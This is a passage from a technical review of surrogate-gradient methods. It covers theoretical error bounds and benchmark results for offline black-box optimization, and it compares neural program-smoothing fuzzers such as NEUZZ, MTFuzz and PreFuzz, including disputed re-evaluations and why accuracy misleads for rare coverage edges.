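Engineers doing offline optimization face the same problem as an attacker who cannot query the target. The engineers have a fixed set of designs with measured scores, such as robot bodies and their speeds, and want a better design without running new tests during the search. Many train a surrogate on this data and follow its gradient to new designs. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) notes that this search can exploit regions where the surrogate overestimates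 performance "without warning".

Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, bounded the damage from a wrong gradient. They compared two searches from the same starting point, one guided by the target's gradient and the other by the surrogate's. Both take m steps, each equal to the gradient times a step size λ. The difference between the target's final values is at most

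m λ ℓ (1 + λμ)^(m−1) × d

Here d is the largest gradient error at any input, ℓ limits how fast the target's value can change with distance, and μ limits how fast its gradient can change. The proof bounds the effect of the error at each of the m steps and adds these bounds together. A single step along the wrong gradient puts the search at most λd away from where the true gradient would have taken it. The target's gradient can differ between those two points, so each later step can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + λμ. Multiplying the final distance by ℓ bounds the resulting difference in the target's value.

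The factor (1 + λμ)^(m−1) grows exponentially with the number of steps, m. Hoang and colleagues respond that if the step size λ is at most 1/m, the factor stays below e^μ for any number of steps. But e^μ is already about 22,000 when μ is 10. Their own searches also depart from the theorem by using Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step. The searches took 150 steps, and on tasks with discrete inputs the step size was 0.01, which is above the limit of 1/150.

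In the two-variable example, the bound is too large even though the target is not extreme. With many small steps and mλ = 1, the search guided by the target reaches 0.43 and the search guided by the surrogate reaches −0.37, a difference of 0.80. The bound is about 12 if ℓ is the target's steepest slope in the rectangle between (0, 0) and (1, 2).

For the usual attacks on classifiers, the theorem has a more basic limitation, because it assumes that a small gradient error causes a small error in the step. In FGSM and PGD, a tiny error can flip a sign and move that element by the full step in the wrong direction. Conversely, doubling the surrogate's gradient everywhere would make d as large as the target's whole gradient without changing any signed step.

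The largest error at any input is also the wrong quantity for a search that visits only a few inputs. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, require accuracy only where the search computes a gradient. Their result is for minimizing a convex function, one whose surface curves upward like a bowl or is flat, and for the average of the points that the search visits. After T steps, that average is within

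(G + ζ)D / √T + ζD

of the minimum. G is the largest size of the target's gradient, ζ is the largest gradient error along the path, and D is the greatest distance between two allowed inputs. The first term shrinks as the search takes more steps. The second doesn't, and it has the same form as the path bound, an error times a distance.

Even this bound is of little use for an image attack. With a budget of 8/255, two altered versions of a CIFAR-10 picture can be 3.48 apart, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. If the target is linear and the surrogate's gradient error is half the length of w, the second term is 1.74‖w‖. That is as much as any attack within the budget could gain, so the bound guarantees nothing. But an error of that size can turn the gradient by at most 30 degrees, so a step along the surrogate's gradient achieves at least 87% of the best gain for its length. The guarantee also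 doesn't formally apply to image classifiers, because their loss isn't generally convex.

Predicting a function well on average does not guarantee finding its minimum. Qian and colleagues describe a result by Balkanski and Singer for a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average from a modest number of examples, and an algorithm with full access to them can minimize them efficiently. But no algorithm given only the examples can guarantee a value much closer than 1/2 to the minimum, because the examples reveal almost all of the function except the part that determines where the minimum is.

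### Does gradient matching improve the search?

Hoang and colleagues' theorem suggests training the surrogate to match the target's gradient, but the data don't contain that gradient. Their method, MATCH-OPT, instead uses pairs of designs from the data. For each pair, it trains the surrogate so that the integral of its gradient along the line between the two designs matches the difference in their measured scores. It arranges the designs into sequences with rising scores, so that the pairs resemble the steps of a search, and adds an ordinary loss on the scores.

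MATCH-OPT is closer to ordinary training than its name suggests. The exact integral of a gradient between two points is the difference in the function's values, as Hoang and colleagues state in their derivation. With the exact integral, the loss averaged over all pairs is twice the variance of the surrogate's prediction error. That is ordinary squared error with any constant offset removed, so, like squared error, it leaves the slopes undetermined. In practice, MATCH-OPT approximates the integral from the gradient at six points on each line, and this approximation does penalize fine ripples.

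Hoang and colleagues tested the method on six design tasks. Each search produced 128 designs, and the table below gives the best and median scores. A score of 1 matches the best design in a larger, hidden dataset.

| Task | Best, plain gradient ascent | Best, MATCH-OPT | Median, plain gradient ascent | Median, MATCH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.271 | 0.931 | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.742 | 0.887 |
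| Hopper controller | 0.780 | 1.572 | 0.089 | 0.393 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 | 0.732 | 0.641 | 0.439 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.510 | 0.594 |
| DNA, length 10 | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.720 |

Plain gradient ascent did very badly on the Ant task, where Qian and colleagues report a score of 0.273 for it. All 128 designs it produced were worse than the best design in the training data, which scored 0.565. MATCH-OPT avoided this, but it had lower medians on the superconductor task and the longer DNA task.

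Across all six tasks, MATCH-OPT had the best average rank among ten methods. CMA-ES, which searches by sampling and doesn't use the surrogate's gradient, ranked second when methods were compared by their best design, but second worst when they were compared by their median design.

These results don't establish that better gradients caused the improvement. The true gradients on these tasks are unknown, so Hoang and colleagues measured gradient error only on a standard test function with four inputs. MATCH-OPT estimated gradients no more accurately than ordinary training when the test inputs were distributed like the training data, but more accurately when they came from a narrower distribution. The narrower distribution has the same center, so although they call this a test outside the training distribution, it mostly covers inputs near the middle of the training data, whereas a search that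 climbs a surrogate's errors tends to move away from the data.

Later comparisons are less favorable to MATCH-OPT. Qian and colleagues ranked it 8.7 on average among 25 methods on five tasks, compared with 12.0 for plain gradient ascent. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), its average rank was 4.0 among seven methods. Lyu and colleagues' own method ranked best, at 1.6. It trains the surrogate to rank the best designs in the data above the rest and ignores the exact scores.

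If a surrogate ranks every pair of inputs correctly, its output is an increasing function of the target's, and its gradient points the same way as the target's wherever neither is zero. Nearly correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the gradients agree. The rippled surrogate, for example, ranks distant inputs correctly but many neighboring ones wrongly. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that unstable gradients can make a search fail even when the overall ranking is right.

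Gradient matching also needs enough data. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) kept only the lowest-scoring 1% of each dataset. MATCH-OPT then had an average rank of 6.92 among ten methods, worse than plain gradient ascent at 5.17. Their own method, OptBias, had an average rank of 1.33. It trains the surrogate first on artificial smooth functions fitted to the few real examples, including paths that climb those functions, and then on the real data. OptBias assumes that the target is roughly smooth, at least where its values are high, but a program's branches don't meet that condition.

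## How well do neural surrogates guide software fuzzing?

Unlike the offline searches in the previous section, a fuzzer can run the target on every input it generates, and each run shows at once whether the input reached new code. A bad gradient still wastes runs that could have reached more code. There is no true gradient to check the surrogate's against, so researchers estimate this loss indirectly, by changing the network or the way the fuzzer uses it and counting the edges reached.

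### How NEUZZ uses its network

NEUZZ introduced the gradient-guided fuzzing described in the first section, which researchers call neural program smoothing. She and colleagues designed it to work in rounds:

1. An ordinary fuzzer, AFL, runs for an hour to produce the training inputs. NEUZZ leaves out files larger than 10 KB, about a tenth of what AFL generates.
2. NEUZZ removes edges that none of these inputs reached. It also merges edges that always occur together. This reduces the number of outputs the network must predict from about 65,000 to about 4,000.
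3. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 ReLU units trains for 50 epochs, or complete passes through the data. Its accuracy on held-out inputs averages about 95%.
4. NEUZZ picks 100 of the network's outputs at random and two seeds for each. It differentiates the output with respect to every byte of the seed, then ranks the bytes by the size of the derivative, ignoring the sign.
5. NEUZZ changes the highest-ranked bytes together. It raises bytes with positive derivatives and lowers bytes with negative ones, by 1, then by 2, and so on up to 255, stopping any byte that gets to 0 or 255. It then does the same with every direction reversed. It repeats this for ten groups of bytes, which grow from two bytes to a group that extends to the 1,024th byte in the ranking.
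6. The target runs on all the new files, about 5,000 per seed and a million per round. NEUZZ keeps those that reached new edges, adds them to the earlier inputs that had done so, and retrains the network.

She and colleagues describe the edges in step 4 as unexplored, but the network from step 2 has no output for an edge that no training input reached. *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains that NEUZZ instead looks for alternatives to edges that training inputs have already reached. Suppose a program takes one branch if a certain byte is zero and another otherwise, and training inputs have reached only one of them. If the network's output for that branch has a large derivative with respect to the byte, changing the byte may send the program down the other branch.

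The training data may contain no information about the byte that decides the check, which is a problem for this explanation. If every input that reached the check took the same branch, that branch always appears with the edges leading to the check, and NEUZZ merges them. The gradient then shows which bytes bring the program to the check, not which byte decides the outcome. NEUZZ can still find the other branch if the same byte affects both whether the program reaches the check and which branch it takes, or if one of its byte groups includes the deciding byte.

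### Which gradient errors matter to NEUZZ

If the whole gradient has the wrong sign, NEUZZ still generates the same files, but in a different order, because its ranking ignores signs and it tries every set of changes in both directions. Errors in the size of the derivatives are harmless if they leave the ranking unchanged. If a new edge depends on only one byte, the sign of that byte's derivative doesn't matter, since the two directions together cover all the byte's possible values.

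Wrong relative signs can keep NEUZZ from reaching an edge that depends on several bytes. Suppose that a program takes a new branch if byte a exceeds byte b by at least 160, and that both are 100 in the seed. If the gradient has opposite signs for the two bytes, NEUZZ raises one and lowers the other, and reaches the branch when a is 180 and b is 20. If the signs are the same, the bytes rise and fall together and their difference stays at zero. Changing only one byte isn't enough, because that makes the difference at most 155. With k bytes there are 2^(k−1) combinations of relative signs, or 512 for ten bytes, and NEUZZ tries only one of them for each gradient and group.

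A wrong ranking can keep NEUZZ from ever changing the important byte. In a 10,000-byte file, a random ranking would place a given byte among the first 1,024 about 10% of the time, and in the first pair 0.02% of the time. In a file shorter than 1,024 bytes, NEUZZ eventually changes every byte, so the ranking only determines which bytes change together. This can still matter, because changing another byte may make the program reject the file before it reaches the branch.

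In one test, She and colleagues ran NEUZZ on programs with artificially inserted bugs, each guarded by a comparison with a four-byte number. They modified the programs to expose the comparison one byte at a time. NEUZZ used the gradient only to locate the first byte, then tried all 256 values for that byte and each of the next three, which took at most 1,024 runs per bug. Guessing all four bytes at once could take more than four billion runs.

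### Did more accurate networks reach more code?

In 24-hour runs on ten real programs, NEUZZ reached more new edges than any of the five fuzzers compared with it. Its lead over AFL was largest on readelf, which displays the contents of executable files, with 4,942 edges to AFL's 746. The lead was smallest on the small compression library zlib, with 376 edges to AFL's 374. NEUZZ found 60 bugs, compared with AFL's 29.

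She and colleagues attribute much of this performance to the network's accuracy. To test the model's effect, they ran NEUZZ for a million mutations with each of three models: a linear model, the usual network, and a network retrained on what the first million mutations had found. The table also includes AFL's result from a separate million-mutation comparison. The last three programs process JPEG, XML and PDF files.

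| Program | AFL | Linear model | Network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readelf | 213 | 1,723 | 1,800 | 2,020 |
| libjpeg | 28 | 63 | 89 | 159 |
| libxml | 19 | 117 | 256 | 297 |
| mupdf | 32 | 93 | 260 | 329 |

On readelf, the linear model reached 96% as many edges as the network, even though, for any given edge, it ranks the bytes in the same order for every seed. The order is fixed because the model's derivatives are always proportional to the same weights. The linear model probably did well on readelf because executable files begin with a header whose fields have fixed positions. XML and PDF files are less regular, and the network reached 2.2 times as many edges as the linear model on libxml and 2.8 times as many on mupdf.

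These results don't establish that accuracy caused the gains, because She and colleagues don't give the accuracy of each version. The linear model may have predicted coverage nearly as well as the neural network but had worse gradients, like some of the fluid-simulation networks described earlier. Retraining raised coverage by 12% to 79%, but it also added data from parts of the program that the first network had never seen. Even with the old network, these new inputs could have raised coverage by serving as better seeds. Isolating the effect of accuracy would require using the same data and seeds and varying only the amount of training.

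She and colleagues did keep the training data fixed when they compared networks of different sizes, again over a million mutations:

| Hidden layers | readelf | libjpeg | libxml | mupdf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 4,096 units | 1,800 | 89 | 256 | 260 |
| 1 layer of 8,192 units | 1,658 | 57 | 172 | 94 |
| 3 layers of 4,096 units | 1,714 | 80 | 140 | 82 |
| 3 layers of 8,192 units | 1,584 | 79 | 99 | 88 |

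The smallest network was best on all four programs. In 7 of the other 12 cases, the larger network reached fewer edges than the linear model. She et al. suggest that the three-layer networks were harder to train and tended to overfit. That would be a clear case of poor training damaging an attack, but they again give no accuracies to support it. Each entry is also a single number, with no measure of variation between runs.

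### An attack on the coverage network

Wang and Robinson (2023) comment directly on poor training in *Vulnerability Detection Through an Adversarial Fuzzing Algorithm*. They added a surrogate to AFL and attacked it with JSMA, which changes only the highest-ranked elements. The surrogate had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 94% accuracy. While AFL ran as usual, a separate process used the network to make files aimed at the 50 edges AFL had reached least often. AFL then mutated these files further, and the network retrained on the results.

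Wang and Robinson changed JSMA in two ways. The original attack favors input elements that raise the output for the chosen class and lower the outputs for the others. Because a program can reach many edges in one run, they considered only the output for the chosen edge. They also stopped JSMA from changing the zero bytes used to pad short files, although their FGSM attack did change them.

The table gives average coverage over three 24-hour runs. FairFuzz also concentrates on rarely reached edges, but it doesn't use a neural network.

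| Program | AFL | AFL++ | FairFuzz | AFL with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libxml2 | 5,002 | 5,441 | 4,688 | 5,154 |
| libpng | 1,690 | 1,727 | 1,750 | 1,713 |
| openssl_x509 | 1,144 | 1,298 | 1,287 | 1,255 |
| mupdf | 360 | 388 | 355 | 417 |

The surrogate improved AFL on all four programs, by an average of 7.5%, but AFL++ did better on three of them. In shorter tests on Fuzzgoat, a program with deliberate bugs, the surrogate version found the most paths and crashes even though its extra computation slowed it down. It found 90 paths per million runs, compared with 73 for AFL. But FairFuzz also found 90, so the improvement may have come from concentrating on rare edges rather than from the gradient.

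Wang and Robinson write that they saw "a fall in performance when we train the network inadequately". They explain that the gradients may be inaccurate, and more so when the network itself is inaccurate. Their remark supports the idea that poor training weakens gradient-guided fuzzing, but they give no figures for the fall and don't say how little training was inadequate.

### MTFuzz and the choice of training data

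She, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *MTFuzz*, tried to get better gradients by giving the network more to learn. Besides edge coverage, the MTFuzz network predicts two other things about a run. One is how close the program came to each edge, scored as 1 if it took the edge, 0.5 if it took an edge leading directly to it, and 0 otherwise. The other is which chain of function calls led to each edge. The three predictions share most of the network, which first compresses the input into 512 numbers, z₁ to z₅₁₂. MTFuzz scores byte i by

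S(i) = Σⱼ |∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ|

and tries every value of the 1,024 bytes with the highest scores. The score isn't tied to any particular edge, so a byte that controls one rare edge may rank low if it has little effect on the 512 shared numbers.

MTFuzz reached about twice as many edges as NEUZZ on average over ten programs, and found 71 bugs to NEUZZ's 60. Better gradients may explain only part of this improvement, because MTFuzz also intercepts the values that a program compares and copies them directly into the input, which solves some checks without a gradient.

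In one-hour runs, She and colleagues tested several design choices separately. Fuzzing with a network that predicted all three kinds of coverage reached an average of 23% more edges than fuzzing with one that predicted edge coverage alone. Adding only one of the extra tasks sometimes reduced coverage. On libjpeg, it fell from 190 edges to 135 when the network also learned about function calls.

The choice of inputs for retraining had a larger effect. MTFuzz keeps every input that reached a new edge and then selects inputs that reach the rarest known edges. With the same network and training settings, MTFuzz reached 1.66 times as many edges with this method as with random selection. This is some of the best evidence that training data matter to these fuzzers, although the selection may also have given MTFuzz better seeds to mutate.

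MTFuzz also shows that 95% accuracy may mean little when few inputs reach the rarer edges. With the ordinary loss, the network recognized only 75% of the edges that inputs had reached (its recall). A loss that penalized such misses more heavily raised recall to 90% but also increased false alarms. The reported F1-scores, which combine recall and precision, imply that precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell from about 66% to 60%. She and colleagues didn't compare MTFuzz's coverage under the two losses, so they didn't show that higher recall gave more useful gradients.

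### A test on 28 programs

Wu and colleagues ran NEUZZ and MTFuzz on 28 programs, made up of nine of the original ten and 19 that appear often in other fuzzing research. They ran each fuzzer five times for 24 hours and averaged the results. NEUZZ reached 10.5% more edges than AFL, whereas in its original paper it had reached 2.7 times as many. NEUZZ beat AFL on only 10 of the 19 added programs.

The original result nevertheless held up on the original programs. Wu and colleagues mainly counted edges with AFL's own reporting tool, but they also gave results for the measure used in the NEUZZ and MTFuzz papers, which they considered biased. Adding up their figures for each set of programs gives NEUZZ's coverage as a multiple of AFL's:

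| Programs | Original measure | AFL's reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nine original programs | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 19 added programs | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| All 28 | 1.35 | 1.11 |

Both the measure and the choice of programs therefore contributed to NEUZZ's original advantage. On the added programs, NEUZZ had no overall advantage by either measure. One large library, libsass, accounts for most of its deficit in the last column, and without it the two fuzzers are about equal. Wu and colleagues found that NEUZZ and MTFuzz tended to do better on larger programs. They suggest that in a small program, ordinary fuzzing has often already explored the alternatives to a known edge, so changing the deciding byte reaches no new edges even when the gradient identifies that byte correctly.

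### How much does the gradient contribute?

Wu and colleagues also tested changes to the two fuzzers. In one test, they reversed the ranking so that the fuzzer focused on the bytes with the smallest derivatives. In another, they replaced NEUZZ's network with a convolutional network or one of two recurrent networks, which process the input as a sequence. They also turned off Crack, a part of MTFuzz that finds important bytes without gradients, by changing each byte and monitoring the program's variables.

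| Fuzzer | Average edges | Compared with AFL |
|---|---|---|
| AFL | 20,265 | |
| NEUZZ | 22,395 | +10.5% |
| NEUZZ, reversed ranking | 20,724 | +2.3% |
| NEUZZ, convolutional network | 22,665 | +11.8% |
| NEUZZ, recurrent network (LSTM) | 23,130 | +14.1% |
| NEUZZ, two-way recurrent network (Bi-LSTM) | 22,883 | +12.9% |
| MTFuzz | 22,070 | +8.9% |
| MTFuzz, reversed ranking | 20,007 | −1.3% |
| MTFuzz without Crack | 20,648 | +1.9% |

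Reversing the ranking lowered coverage for both fuzzers, so the gradients contained useful information about which bytes to change. But NEUZZ reached only 7.5% fewer edges with the ranking reversed, and it did better than the normal version on five programs. On the nine original programs, the reversed version kept about three quarters of NEUZZ's advantage over AFL. A random ranking would probably have done better than a reversed one, so the gradients may contribute even less than these figures suggest.

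Most of NEUZZ's advantage on those programs must therefore have come from something other than a correct ranking, possibly the way it changes bytes. She and colleagues note that many of the bugs NEUZZ found came from extreme values, such as a huge number in a field that sets how much memory to allocate. NEUZZ tries such values for every byte in its groups, which eventually include all the bytes in a short file.

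The choice of network made little difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that a simple network may be sufficient, because the fuzzer uses it to relate bytes to known edges and doesn't need good predictions for new inputs. That conclusion may be too strong, since they compared types of network rather than well-trained and poorly trained versions of the same network. The larger networks in the NEUZZ paper did much worse than the small one, although that test ran for a million mutations rather than a full day.

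MTFuzz without Crack barely beat AFL and did worse than NEUZZ, which suggests that the extra prediction tasks helped little on this wider set of programs. Adding Crack raised MTFuzz's coverage by 6.9%.

### Combining gradients with random mutation

AFL first applies a fixed series of changes to each seed, then makes random combinations of changes in what its developers call the havoc stage. Wu and colleagues found that the havoc stage discovered 2.26 new edges per second, compared with 0.10 for the fixed stage and 0.26 for NEUZZ. AFL's overall rate was only 0.24, which implies that it spent about 6% of its time on havoc. The havoc rate is partly due to the seeds that the fixed stage supplies, but NEUZZ was evidently beating a baseline that spent little time in its most productive stage.

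Wu and colleagues therefore built PreFuzz, which makes two changes to NEUZZ. It skips computing gradients for known edges whose alternatives the fuzzer has already explored, which excluded 24% of the edges. It also adds a stage of random mutation in which the gradient influences the choice of bytes. PreFuzz reached an average of 32,042 edges, 43% more than NEUZZ and 58% more than AFL, and found 149 distinct crashes, compared with 92 for NEUZZ.

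The random stage produced most of this gain. Adding it to NEUZZ without the better choice of edges raised coverage to 28,636. In PreFuzz, the random stage found 3.66 new edges per second, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary gradient-guided stage.

PreFuzz's random stage also found edges 62% faster than AFL's havoc stage, which Wu and colleagues attribute to both better seeds and gradient guidance. Testing a random stage with the same seeds but no gradient would show how much each contributed. Wu and colleagues also question whether a fuzzer needs a neural network to relate bytes to edges, and they suggest looking for methods that take less computation.

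### Neural fuzzing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about whether NEUZZ can compete with newer conventional fuzzers. The later MLFuzz re-evaluation found that it can't, but She and colleagues attribute that conclusion to mistakes in the study.

Recent fuzzers often use large language models instead of a surrogate's gradient. These models can write valid inputs from their knowledge of a format, whereas NEUZZ must learn which bytes matter from a couple of thousand examples. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) describes G2FUZZ, in which a language model writes small programs that generate files such as images. Coverage feedback then shows which changes to these generators are useful. G2FUZZ performed best on nine of ten programs, and AFL++ performed best on the tenth, using a mode that records the values a program compares.

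*FunFuzz* (2026) uses language models to fuzz compilers. The model writes C and C++ code for several separate populations of test programs, and the fuzzer occasionally copies successful examples between populations. On GCC-based targets, it reached up to 27.1% more coverage in C and up to 31.0% more in C++ than Fuzz4All, an earlier fuzzer based on language models. Like NEUZZ, FunFuzz uses coverage to decide which inputs to keep, but it has no coverage-predicting network whose gradient could be wrong.

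*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) surveys 55 studies and has a separate category for test generation by language models, but not for neural program smoothing. Its main criticism of feedback-driven testing is that the tools learn from running a program but make little use of its internal structure. This also applies to NEUZZ, whose network is trained only on input bytes and the edges they reach. If no training input has taken a branch, the network has no direct evidence about which bytes control it, even when the source code shows this plainly.

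## Were the networks in these fuzzers trained well enough?

High coverage doesn't prove that a fuzzer has a well-trained network, because NEUZZ also gained from how it changes bytes. The main evidence for the network itself is the accuracy of about 95% that She and colleagues reported on held-out inputs. But most inputs miss most edges, so a network can be right nearly every time by always predicting a miss. Nicolae and colleagues used stricter measures in a large re-evaluation and found that the network's predictions were no better than guesses on at least two programs. NEUZZ's creators rejected the re-evaluation as badly run, complaining among other things that it gave the network the wrong training data.

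### AFL against NEUZZ on 23 programs

Nicolae and colleagues ran six fuzzers on each of 23 programs for 24 hours, 30 times over, which took more than 11 years of processor time. Three were conventional: AFL, AFL++ and HavocMAB, which learns during a run which random mutations are working. The other three used a neural network: NEUZZ, PreFuzz and Neuzz++, a new version of NEUZZ that the researchers wrote to fix practical problems in the original.

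AFL reached more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. In the original NEUZZ paper, NEUZZ reached more code than AFL on all ten programs. In the 28-program study by Wu and colleagues, NEUZZ was ahead on about half of the programs they added.

Neuzz++ did better than NEUZZ, but the conventional fuzzers still beat the neural ones almost everywhere, so practical problems in the original code probably don't explain the whole gap. The rest could come from the method itself, or from something NEUZZ and Neuzz++ shared in these runs, such as poor training data.

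### Why accuracy misleads when few inputs reach an edge

For each input and each edge, the network predicts whether the input will reach the edge. A prediction of "reached" is either a true positive (TP) or a false positive (FP), and a prediction of "not reached" is either a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN). Three common measures use these counts:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
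- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "reached" predictions that are correct
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual hits that the network predicts

Suppose that 69 of 1,000 inputs reach a certain edge. The table compares three imaginary networks.

| Network | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "not reached" | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | undefined | 0 |
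| Predicts "reached" for 100 inputs at random | 7 | 93 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Has learned something useful | 50 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The first network has learned nothing about the inputs, and its gradient is zero everywhere. Yet its accuracy is eight points above random guessing and only two points below that of the third network, which is useful. An attacker who judged the networks by accuracy would see little reason to prefer the third to the first.

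Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give a similar example with two sets of 20 cases. Half the cases are positive in one set, and a quarter are in the other. A classifier that gets 60% of the positives and 60% of the negatives right has an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets. Its precision is 0.6 on the balanced set but 0.33 on the other, where two out of three positive predictions are wrong.

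The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, so precision and recall depend on the threshold chosen for counting an edge as "reached". A low threshold catches more of the inputs that reach the edge but also produces more false alarms. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers compute both measures at every threshold and plot precision against recall. The area under this curve, PR-AUC, is 1 for a network that gives every input that reaches the edge a higher output than every input that misses it.

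As Saito and Rehmsmeier explain, a classifier that guesses at random has a PR-AUC equal to the share of positives, which here are the inputs that reach a given edge. This is because, at any threshold, the inputs it picks reach the edge about as often as inputs in the whole set do. A score of 0.3 is therefore good for an edge that 1% of inputs reach, but no better than guessing for one that 30% reach.

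### What the network had learned about harfbuzz and libpng

Nicolae and colleagues tested the network in Neuzz++ on the tenth of the inputs they had kept out of training. They computed each measure for every edge, then averaged over the edges. The programs included harfbuzz, which lays out text in fonts, and libpng, which reads PNG images.

| Program | Average share of inputs reaching an edge | Accuracy | PR-AUC |
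|---|---|---|---|
| harfbuzz | 6.9% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| libpng | 28.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |

On harfbuzz, the network's accuracy is 93.1%, the same as always predicting "not reached". Its PR-AUC is also the same as for guessing.

For libpng, the PR-AUC is again the value for guessing, although the accuracy is higher than the 0.71 that always predicting "not reached" would give. A network can get both scores by learning how common each edge is and ignoring the input. Suppose 87% of inputs reach each edge in the most common fifth, and 14.25% reach each of the other edges. On average, 28.8% of inputs then reach a given edge. A network that always predicts "reached" for the first group and "not reached" for the second has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average PR-AUC of 0.288.

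Those shares are invented, but the real network behaved similarly. Nicolae and colleagues plotted its predictions for libpng and found them almost constant.

A network whose outputs are almost constant can still have a gradient that points in the right direction, as the saturated classifier in the second section showed. PR-AUC would not penalize such a network, because it depends only on the order of the outputs. If inputs that reach an edge had outputs of 0.1002 and the others had 0.1001, the score would be a perfect 1. The network's actual score means that even the small differences between its outputs had little to do with which inputs reached the edge.

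This matters because the difference between a network's outputs for two inputs is the integral of its gradient along the line between them. If the network orders held-out inputs no better than chance, integrating its gradient along those lines gives no useful information about their order either. The gradient could still be informative at individual points, but these scores are no evidence that it was.

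Wu and colleagues argue that NEUZZ doesn't need good predictions for new inputs, which could defend such a network. But every mutated file is a new input, and testing on held-out inputs is one of the few ways to check whether the network can predict what happens when the bytes change.

The check is weakest for rare edges. If five inputs reach an edge and a random tenth of all inputs is held out for testing, there is a 59% chance that none of the five is in the test set. The check then can't measure whether the network recognizes inputs that reach that edge. Rare edges also matter most to a fuzzer, since AFL has usually already explored around the common ones.

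As Nicolae and colleagues point out, the network has no outputs for edges that no training input has reached, and better training can't add them. Even a network with a PR-AUC of 1 on the known edges would provide no gradient for the unreached ones, which are the edges the fuzzer is mainly meant to find.

### How rare edges spoil the gradient

The way fuzzers collect inputs makes this imbalance hard to avoid. AFL keeps an input when it reaches something new, so for a while that input may be the only one in the training set that reaches a certain edge. In their MTFuzz paper, She et al. warn that a network trained with the ordinary loss will probably misclassify such edges. On objdump and libjpeg, their network missed 35% of the hits.

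A simplified network shows how imbalance affects training. Suppose the network has one weight per byte for a certain edge, and that k of its N training inputs reach that edge. The easiest thing to learn is how common the edge is, so the output soon settles near p = k/N for every input. At that point, the slope of the total training loss with respect to the weight on byte i is

N p(1 − p) × (mᵢ − rᵢ)

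where mᵢ is the byte's average value in the inputs that miss the edge and rᵢ is its average in the inputs that reach it. This slope is what drives the network to learn which bytes matter. With 2,000 training inputs, N p(1 − p) is 500 if half of them reach the edge, but only about 1 if a single input does. For the same difference in byte values, the rare edge has one five-hundredth of the influence on training.

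In NEUZZ, all edges also share a hidden layer, so the common edges largely determine what that layer learns. The weights leading to a rare edge's output may stay close to their random starting values. NEUZZ ranks the bytes by comparing their derivatives only with one another. Even very small derivatives that mostly reflect the random starting weights therefore produce a complete ranking, which the fuzzer uses for thousands of runs.

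MTFuzz tries to correct this with a weighted loss. For each edge, She and colleagues multiply the penalty for a missed hit by

β = (number of inputs that don't reach the edge) / (number that do)

If one input in 2,000 reaches the edge, β is 1,999. In the simplified network, the constant output then settles at 1/2 instead of 1/2,000. The factor in front of (mᵢ − rᵢ) rises from about 1 to about 1,000, so the rare edge has as much influence as a common one.

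But the weighting can't add missing information. If only one file reached the edge, rᵢ is just the value of byte i in that file. Every byte where the file differs from the average looks relevant, and the network can't distinguish the bytes the program checked from the rest. A larger weight makes the network learn all these differences faster, including the accidental ones.

### The objections of NEUZZ's authors

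In their 2024 rebuttal, She and colleagues call the main conclusion of the re-evaluation "entirely wrong". Three of their objections concern the way Nicolae and colleagues ran NEUZZ:

- An initialization bug affected persistent mode, in which a fuzzer runs many inputs in one process instead of starting a new process for each. This mode is much faster, so a fuzzer that can't use it properly may run far fewer inputs in 24 hours.
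- A program crash interfered with the fuzzing.
- The evaluation failed to collect some of NEUZZ's results, so its reported coverage was too low.

If these objections are right, they could explain a large part of AFL's 20 wins without the network being at fault. Coverage after 24 hours depends on speed as well as guidance, and inputs left out of the count do not raise the measured coverage.

NEUZZ is supposed to learn from an hour of AFL's deterministic stage, which applies a fixed series of changes. The fourth objection from She and colleagues is that the re-evaluation instead trained the network on noisy data from several different seeds, without enough cleaning. They blame the badly trained network for much of NEUZZ's drop in performance.

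The source of the training data probably matters. AFL's deterministic stage changes a small piece of a file at a time. If a seed and its altered copy differ only in byte 7 and the program takes a different branch, byte 7 must be responsible, and a network trained on many such pairs can learn which bytes control which edges. AFL's random stage changes many places at once, so any of those changes could explain a different branch. Files from unrelated seeds may differ in thousands of bytes, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one branch. Such data could contain the accidental differences that make rare edges hard to learn.

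She and her colleagues corrected the problems and compared NEUZZ with AFL on four programs, with five runs of each. They report that NEUZZ consistently reached more code than AFL, and give corrected speeds as well as coverage.

Five runs are few, but that isn't the main weakness. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, observes that statistical tests make little sense with few repetitions. But a standard rank test can detect a large difference with five runs of each fuzzer. If there were no real difference between NEUZZ and AFL, the chance that all five runs of one would beat all five runs of the other would be 2 in 252, or 0.8%. A small difference is much easier to detect with thirty runs.

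The small number of programs is a bigger problem. NEUZZ's results in the study by Wu and colleagues varied so much between programs that four could easily misrepresent the other 19 in the re-evaluation. The rebuttal also compares NEUZZ only with AFL. Beating AFL would restore part of NEUZZ's original claim, but wouldn't show that it can compete with AFL++, which Nicolae and colleagues also tested.

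### Do the objections affect the network test?

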